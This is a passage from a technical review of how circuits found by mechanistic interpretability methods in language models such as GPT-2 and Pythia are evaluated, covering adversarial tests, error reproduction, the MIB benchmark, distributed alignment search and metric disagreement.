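*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) kept the sentence structure, which the new prompts above changed, and looked for the ordinary prompts on which a circuit does worst. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which supply the activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. If the model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.6 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

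On IOI, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. For the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". This test is demanding because the replacement prompts could mention a different object and place, whereas only the names differed in the original experiments. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing the object and place shouldn't matter, because the circuit doesn't use them according to its published account.

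They also ran the milder version, in which the object and place match. The average divergence on IOI fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the worst cases, the circuit predicted the subject or a name from the replacement prompt with high confidence, while the model answered correctly. This result is stronger evidence against the circuit than the result of the harsher version, because the circuit was supposed to hold under the milder conditions.

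A second circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. A third circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, and the circuit tended to wrongly predict "file", a parameter that occurred only in that prompt.

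For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Their ten worst pairs only partly support this, because four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a typical woman's name and the replacement prompt contains only typical men's names, so gender could also contribute.

Other work also suggests that the object matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small itself on 300 IOI prompts and found it 79.7% accurate. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so their error rate isn't comparable with rates from studies that only compare the two names. An SAE latent labelled "cryptographic keys"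 was the strongest correlate of failure, but removing it from the activations didn't help.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should cover its mistakes as well as its successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored circuits separately on prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes when choosing between the two names on 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

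The table shows four circuits under mean ablation. Edge Pruning, like edgewise subnetwork probing, trains a mask over edges.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

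The three automatic methods had been set to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes, so an objective that rewards only right answers can't explain why the circuits match wrong answers less well. The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain it either. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Gemma model gave wrong answers to 38% of the examples used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

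Part of the gap arises because models tend to have low confidence when they are wrong, and a small change can then flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers on which the model had equally low confidence. In one Llama circuit, agreement on correct answers dropped from 80.0% to 46.7% under this comparison, below the 54.9% for errors, so that circuit did poorly on low-confidence answers in general. On IOI, however, a gap remained for every circuit and every kind of ablation they tried.

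They then searched all the heads at various token positions for what the 26-head circuit was missing, and found 63 additions that made it reproduce many of the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and simply shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

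With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 errors, many of them caused by the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Much of this effect passed through the S-Inhibition Heads. When their signal was altered, the Name Mover Heads still copied a name, but the wrong one. This explains how heads outside the published circuit can change the answer without changing what the heads inside it do. The case study covers one circuit, and about a quarter of the errors on the new prompts remain unexplained.

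### Formal tests of a circuit

None of these results says how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual informal claims into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the requirement is |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1.
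- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence means that information relevant to the task survives elsewhere.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six circuits. Two compiled Tracr circuits passed all three. Of two circuits from very small transformers, the one for continuing a repeated sequence passed independence and minimality, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the year circuit, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three.

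Equivalence is a strict requirement, because a circuit that is nearly always weaker than the model fails it, however small the difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), whose experimental set-up Shi and colleagues used, reports an average logit difference of 3.24 for the IOI circuit and 4.11 for the model, so a failure is unsurprising. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

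Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random set of edges. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit.

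Oddly, in the necessity test, ablating the circuit for IOI or the year task did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when activations were replaced with those from similar prompts, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the effect of removing it. They also didn't measure how often the ideal tests miss a real violation, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together, the tests suggest that the IOI circuit contains much of what matters for the task, but isn't exactly the right set of components.

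### Does another task use the same heads?

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts shared by the circuits for IOI and a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The wording differs from IOI's, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several earlier words and copy it.

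GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium. They first had to repeat the IOI analysis on that model, where they found the same kinds of heads with the same functions, except for the negative head. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, it helps the model answer correctly, because it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score.

They then applied path patching to Colored Objects and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage for both tasks. This gave 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both circuits. The shared heads detect repetition and copy words. The Colored Objects circuit has three "content gatherer" heads in place of the three inhibition heads and the negative head. These carry information about the object in question to the end of the prompt. Blocking their attention to that object cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what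 guessing among three colours would give. Blocking random heads from the same layers had no effect.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues ran the year task on the same model. Only 3 of the 18 components in the year-task circuit were also in the IOI circuit, so circuits in the same model don't always overlap heavily. The researchers acknowledge having no exact way to measure overlap, and the 78% depends on the 2% cut-off.

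In Colored Objects, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but often chose the wrong one. Inhibition heads prevent this kind of mistake in IOI, but here they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues intervened by forcing these heads, along with the negative head, to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative head gave 78.1%.

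The rise in accuracy isn't strong evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The change in the copying heads, which come later in the circuit, is more convincing. As the IOI circuit predicts, they attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. So the connection between inhibition heads and copying heads works on inputs quite unlike IOI sentences. But the model doesn't use this connection well on this task without the intervention, so the experiment is better evidence that the parts can be reused than that the model reuses the whole mechanism.

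### Circuits that differ but do the same thing

Merullo and colleagues extracted only one circuit per task, so the 78% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same task would overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this same-task overlap and found that it can be low.

The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They made four versions that differed only in how common the words were in the model's training data, and a fifth that mixed all four in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on each version three times, with new words each time, in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

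In the initial results, the models seemed to process rare and common words differently, which could have led researchers to report a special mechanism for rare words. Circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands in all five models, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words.

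However, circuits from the same band differed almost as much. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, it was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from the extraction, and frequency added very little.

To test whether the remaining differences had any function, the researchers took the edges common to all five versions and added the edges that ACDC had found for only one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

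transfer efficiency = average gain on the other versions / gain on the edges' own version

Transfer efficiency is 1 when the added edges help equally everywhere. It should be near 0 if they form a special mechanism for rare words, because such a mechanism would help mainly with those words. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own version and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

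The edges common to all five versions were often too few to do the task. In Pythia-1.4b, they kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But the edges found in at least three versions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, which was often wrong on the task. Each run of ACDC had apparently kept a slightly different selection from a set of interchangeable edges.

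The researchers also ran a check that didn't depend on the circuits. They took the activation at the end of one prompt and patched it into a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Patching within a band worked no better, with a difference of at most 0.4 points.

The researchers attribute the weaker performance of common-word circuits on rare words to a difference in size. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain many of the edges in the common-word circuits, so they work on both kinds of word. This explanation fits the data better than two separate mechanisms would, but it also means that "interchangeable" is too strong a word for the individual circuits in Pythia-1.4b, though it suits the edges and activations better.

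### Components or connections?

Most earlier comparisons would have missed this because they used source-level scoring, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and ACDC selects two of those edges. Source-level scoring leaves all 50 active, so the circuit's score includes the effects of 48 edges that it doesn't contain.

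Source-level scoring raised the measured accuracy of the edges common to all five versions by between 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in Pythia-1.4b, where a nearly useless set of edges appeared to do the task almost perfectly. Because this circuit was deliberately incomplete, the figures show how misleading source-level scoring can be, not how much it inflates a typical published result. The effect can also go the other way. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the IOI circuit scored higher when edges were ablated instead of whole heads. Still, comparing heads can't reveal whether two circuits use the same connections, so the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects doesn't show that their connections match.

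### Could the test have found a real difference?

A test that never finds a difference would also have given these results, so the researchers built a positive control, a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven of the ten small transformers they trained on this task learned both rules. In six of these seven, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while ablating MLPs did the reverse. These ablations showed, without any circuit discovery, that the two rules used different parts of the network.

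The same procedure then separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for one rule had an average overlap of 0.79 with each other and 0.21 with circuits for the other rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The main result also held on a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject whose frequency varies. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. One of the five models, Pythia-410m, showed a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points for circuits on their own frequency band. Unlike on the first task, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

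The study has limits, most of which the researchers state. It covers one family of fairly small models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. On the copying task, it could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC made a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so the test could not show whether two frequency bands used the same edge at different positions. The study also did not look for differences between features inside a component. The positive control uses two mechanisms that the researchers designed to be distinct, and competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be harder to separate.

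### Testing each circuit on every condition

The practical rule is to run each circuit on every condition before calling two mechanisms different. If a circuit for condition A works as well on condition B as B's own circuit does, the fact that their edges differ is not evidence that the mechanisms differ. The researchers also recommend scoring by edge, extracting each circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This requires a lot of compute. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours, even though the models are tiny by current standards.

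High overlap also needs checking, because the same head can carry different signals on different prompts. A transfer test should compare the circuit's output with the model's, not just with the right answer. Nainani and colleagues' original circuit would have passed an accuracy test on the prompts with two Marys, even though it misrepresents how the model handles them. In the copying task, the choice of comparison made little difference because the four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time. On a task where the model often fails, a circuit could score well for accuracy in every condition by solving problems the model can't.

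## Does the best method on one benchmark stay best on others?

On planted circuits, EAP ranked last of five discovery methods in one study and ahead of two of them in the next. Each study used 16 models, whereas Mueller and colleagues say papers on circuit methods tend to use only one or two models and one or two tasks. Using a thousand prompts can make the result on one task precise, but it can't show whether the top method's lead comes from the method itself or from the task, the model, the kind of ablation or the way of scoring. To rank methods in general, researchers have to vary the tasks and models and hold the rest fixed.

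### MIB's tasks, models and tracks

Mueller and colleagues built MIB (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) for this purpose. Many researchers had already studied two of its four tasks, IOI and two-digit arithmetic. The other two are simple multiple-choice questions that state the answer in the prompt, such as the colour of a box, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part.

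The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Looking for the mechanism of a task that a model can't do makes little sense, so MIB scores circuits on only 11 combinations of model and task, counting the two parts of ARC separately. GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI, and only Llama is tested on all four tasks. Comparing results across tasks therefore often means comparing different models too.

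Every prompt in MIB has a fixed contrasting prompt that supplies the replacement activations. For example, if Nick offers a nail to someone after he and John visit a car dealership, the contrasting prompt has Bob offering the nail. This removes one of the differences in procedure that Miller and colleagues found could change a circuit's score. MIB also runs circuits uploaded by researchers on a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects.

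The benchmark has two tracks. One tests how well methods find the connections that carry out a task, and the other tests how well they find where in an activation vector a model stores a particular intermediate result, such as the digit carried in an addition.

### Two circuit scores

A discovery method gives every edge a score. MIB uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and computes the faithfulness f of each. It then plots f against k, the proportion of edges in the circuit, and takes two areas:

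CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose we test circuits of only three sizes, with 0%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Method A's circuits have faithfulness 0, 1.4 and 1. The curve averages 0.7 over the first half and 1.2 over the second, so CPR is 0.95. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.4 and 0, which gives a CMD of 0.45. Method B's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.9 and 1, so its CPR is 0.70 and its CMD is 0.30. A has the better (higher) CPR because its half-size circuit outperforms the full model, and B has the better (lower) CMD because its half-size circuit behaves more like the full model. CMD suits someone who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes, while CPR suits someone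 looking for the parts that help with the task.

MIB also uses different circuits for the two metrics. It keeps the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. This makes it easy to misread figures from other papers. MIB reports a CPR of 1.85 for one version of EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which uses MIB's IOI prompts, reports 0.97 for the same method and model. The two papers probably chose their circuits differently, because the CPR and CMD in *Circuit Fingerprints* add up to exactly 1, as they would if both came from one set of circuits that never outperformed the full model.

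Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, although the smallest circuits are the ones a person could hope to read. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for 1% of the area, and those with more than half of the edges account for 50%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, close to the best scores in the benchmark.

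### Which methods led

The table covers some of the methods. Its first column gives AUROC over edges for a small transformer with a planted IOI circuit, and the other columns give CMD. Exact edge patching replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect that EAP estimates. One version of EAP-IG moves gradually between the two prompts at the model's input, and the other does so at each layer's activations, which takes longer. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask over edges. Information flow routes use no intervention and keep an edge if the output of one component resembles the input of the next.

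| Method | Planted IOI (AUROC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
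| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Its lead on CMD is small, with an average of 0.068 over the 11 combinations, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP and 0.095 for the activations version. The activations version was best or joint best on IOI in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, but its CMD on ARC Challenge was about twice that of plain EAP.

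Exact edge patching had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small and one of the worst on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict the effect of removing many together.

An attribution method that scores individual neurons instead of edges had the highest CPR on multiple choice in Gemma and Llama. In Llama, its CPR on that task was 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the inputs version of EAP-IG. On IOI in the same model, however, the inputs version of EAP-IG scored 2.08 and the neuron method scored 0.42.

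The broad ranking was more consistent. Plain EAP and both versions of EAP-IG had a lower CMD than the neuron-scoring method in all 11 combinations. So MIB gives good reason to prefer the leading group to the rest, but much less reason to choose among its members.

Results on the planted model were a poor guide to results on ordinary ones. Across the ten method variants that MIB ran on both, the rank correlation between AUROC on the planted circuit and CMD on IOI, counting a lower CMD as better, is about 0.65 for Qwen and about zero for GPT-2 small. Much of the difference comes from exact edge patching, which did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. The method that did best overall on ordinary models tied with information flow routes on the planted one, even though information flow routes did worse than random scores on IOI in Gemma and Llama. The comparison uses two different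 measures and only one planted model, so it doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

The choice of ablation may account for part of the mismatch. MIB computes faithfulness by replacing activations with those from the contrasting prompt, which favours methods that use the same replacement when searching for circuits. Plain EAP did better with contrasting prompts than with mean ablation on ordinary models, but mean ablation did slightly better on the planted circuit, where the correct circuit doesn't depend on how MIB measures faithfulness.

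The new names and objects in the private test set made almost no difference on IOI, and the winning method's CMD matched its public score to two decimal places in all four models. The private result on ARC Challenge is harder to explain. The winner's CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31, below the 0.47 scored by information flow routes, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. Either the circuits chosen for CPR depended heavily on the particular questions or one of the published figures is wrong.

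### Distributed alignment search

MIB's second track starts with a guess about the steps of a model's calculation. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might first compute the carry from the units, which is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a researcher replaces the part of the model's activation that holds the carry in 17 + 25 with the same part from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

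Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right part of the activation by training. It learns a few directions u₁ … uₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and swaps only the activation's components along them:

h(new) = h(base) + Σ (uᵢ · h(source) − uᵢ · h(base)) uᵢ

For example, along the single direction (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 and a source activation of (1, 5) has a component of 4.6. The swap therefore adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, giving (4.2, 2.6), and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to make the model's answers match the predictions as often as possible. DAS searches for the location without changing the network, whereas interchange intervention training uses the same kind of swap but changes the network to fit a chosen location.

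Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with swapping the whole activation vector and with masks that select among its neurons, its principal components or the latents of a public SAE. DAS usually did best, as expected of the only method that learns its directions from examples of the variable.

Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored lower than plain neurons in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 percentage points. At the best layer, they scored higher in three, by one point each time. These results count against using SAEs to locate a variable that the researcher has already named. Marks defends using SAEs when no dataset isolates the concept, which these comparisons don't test.

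The ranking of the weaker methods depended on the task. The proposed steps for multiple choice and ARC Easy are the same, finding the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. Yet principal components beat SAE latents in all four comparisons on ARC Easy and lost three of four on multiple choice. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 multiple-choice examples were too few to compute good components.

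RAVEL, the causal-editing test often used for SAEs, is also part of this track and showed a larger reversal. For the answer letter in multiple choice, swapping the whole vector succeeded 100% of the time at the best layer in Gemma and Llama, at least as good as DAS. This swap has to succeed at the last token of the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector. On RAVEL, swapping the whole vector changes every fact about a city instead of just the target. Its best-layer scores were 53% to 62%, compared with 64% to 85% for DAS and about 50% for an edit that does nothing.

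How SAEs rank on other benchmarks also depends on what researchers compare them with. SAEBench compares SAEs only with one another, so its top SAE could still lose to a simpler method. Mueller and colleagues report that SAEs did poorly against simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The choice of features may matter too. The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge run by BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop, cites a later paper reporting that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features.

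MIB found a clear example of silent failure when it tested for the carry. With pairs of sums chosen so that only the carry differed, DAS seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama. With random pairs, the same analysis failed completely. DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the first set of pairs.

### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and got a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the previous overall winner, but it submitted results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen. A second team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. Its CMD was among the best in nearly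 every test, but on multiple choice in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third team scored whole paths through the model, and its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best. They describe their figures as private-test results, but the figures for the older methods match MIB's public-test results, so a lead of one or two hundredths may not be meaningful.

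In the second track, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. The extended method isolated a city's country in Llama with an average success of 70%, compared with 58% for ordinary DAS, but the one version the team tried on the carry did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can "find" a variable that the model doesn't use, much as a large probe can memorise its labels.

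### When the metrics disagree

Researchers also have to choose among many metrics for evaluating attribution maps. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods using 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven metrics concern faithfulness, for example how far a classifier's confidence falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. Six measure whether a map stays stable under small changes to the input, and three measure its complexity. The benchmark covers three types of data: images (photographs and medical images), 3D scans, and point clouds (sets of points that outline an object). Each type has three datasets and three network architectures, giving 7,560 valid combinations of method, metric, dataset and architecture in total.

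Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric, then tested whether a method's ranks varied less from metric to metric than random ranks would. On images, the faithfulness metrics passed this test in 44% of cases and the stability metrics in 40%. Failing doesn't prove that the metrics disagree, since the test has few ranks to work with, but some metrics clearly do. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly change when the model's weights are randomized, ranked first of 17 methods on two faithfulness metrics and last on another.

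The three complexity metrics passed in every case because they all treat each pixel separately. They therefore rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than a single compact patch, and Klein and colleagues doubt that people would agree. Because the metrics share this assumption, they could agree with one another and all be wrong.

Averaged over the metrics, the rankings mostly carried over between datasets and architectures of the same data type, except for LRP and for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Rankings carried over much less well between the data types in LATEC, which didn't include text. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best of any method there. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Its average faithfulness rank was 5.9 on images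 but only 8.0 out of 14 on point clouds, slightly below the middle. These ranks only compare methods with each other, so the top method could still give poor explanations.

### One score or a panel of checks?

A fixed score lets researchers compare methods directly and stops a team from picking the measure that makes its own method look best, but it can rank the wrong circuit higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked which circuit better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts, then whether that circuit also scored higher on faithfulness. For circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing had found on four language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

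The error rate depended heavily on the kind of ablation. Among altered versions of the year-completion circuit, it was 4.4% with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. Geng and colleagues had to use resample ablation to measure how well a circuit reproduced the model's answers, so their standard may make resample ablation look better than it is. Still, the results show that two reasonable scores often rank the same circuits differently.

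CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, reports six checks instead:

- how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves when the rest of the model receives activations from a contrasting prompt
- how much it preserves when the rest is ablated outright
- whether discovery on a different sample of the data gives a similar circuit
- whether the circuit's score survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompts
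- whether it beats random circuits, and circuits with the largest weights, of the same size
- whether it also works on a related task.

An optional seventh check measures whether changes to the model based on the circuit have consistent effects when discovery is repeated.

Their results for IOI in GPT-2 small show why several figures can be useful. The last column compares each method's top 15 components with 15 heads from the published circuit. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path to the model, and IBCircuit trains a mask. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows the relevant part through the model.

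| Method | Contrasting-prompt check | Ablation check | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

CD-T did best on the ablation check but found none of the published heads, while EAP-GP found the most published heads but did badly on ablation. Neither result shows which circuit is right. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of their analysis. ACDC scored low partly because the test forced its set of edges into a fixed number of components.

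A panel of checks reveals such conflicts but doesn't resolve them. It also gives researchers more results to choose from, and Seth and colleagues report only two of the six checks in this comparison. The checks aren't independent either. Most rely on the same kinds of replacement activation, so they could fail together, as LATEC's complexity metrics may have done. The six don't include the comparison with published heads, and none of them requires a model whose mechanism is known.

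A panel is still the better choice for judging a particular circuit if the researcher decides beforehand which check matters most for the intended use. Someone who plans to prune a model can prioritize the ablation check, but explaining the model's mistakes requires comparing the circuit with the model on those mistakes, which none of the six checks does. Fixed scores such as MIB's remain useful for comparing methods if researchers report them separately for each task and model, because an average would have hidden nearly all the reversals described here.

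## Do methods and findings hold in larger models?

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters, but some open models now have more than a trillion. Claims that a method works in models of that size and that findings from smaller models hold there need separate evidence, because the method could work perfectly and find a mechanism that no small model has.

### The IOI mechanism across the Pythia suite

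Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that a mechanism recurs, having found Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads in several Pythia models. They tracked the models on four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training: IOI, completing a year, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing a verb to match its subject. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but looked for circuits only in those from 70 million to 2.8 billion because searching the larger ones took too much compute. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

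For IOI, they also checked whether the algorithm stayed the same. It has three steps: detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it, and adjusting the scores of the two names. For each step, they calculated

share explained = effect of heads with a known role / effect of all heads that feed the step

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads responsible for each step of the circuit generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect at that step, and more than 70% at the last step. For example, if all the heads that feed the Name Mover Heads had a combined effect of 4 logits and the S-Inhibition Heads contributed 3, their share would be 75%. The shares stayed fairly level after the circuit formed, even though individual heads gained and lost roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head, which raises the score of "12" after "11",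 stopped doing so late in training, just as another head took over.

The algorithm therefore seems much more stable than the list of heads. But at a share of 50%, heads with no recognised role account for the other half of the effect, and they could be doing something new.

Tigges and colleagues also explain why the heads that lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small lower the wrong name's score in Pythia. Both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of whichever name occurs more often. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium also helps the model choose the right name, so GPT-2 small, the best-studied model, may be unusual.

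Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The added heads tended to share existing roles rather than divide them into narrower ones, so larger circuits take more work to interpret even when the algorithm is familiar.

All four tasks are easy. Every model except the smallest reached about the same performance, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any faster. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may well show less consistency.

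### What counts as the same mechanism?

Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

- **Function:** the components do the same job.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with the previous-token heads that feed them.
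- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Only the first is strictly necessary, but the others help determine how similar two mechanisms are and where or when to look for one in a new model.

Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token. The score for a head on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

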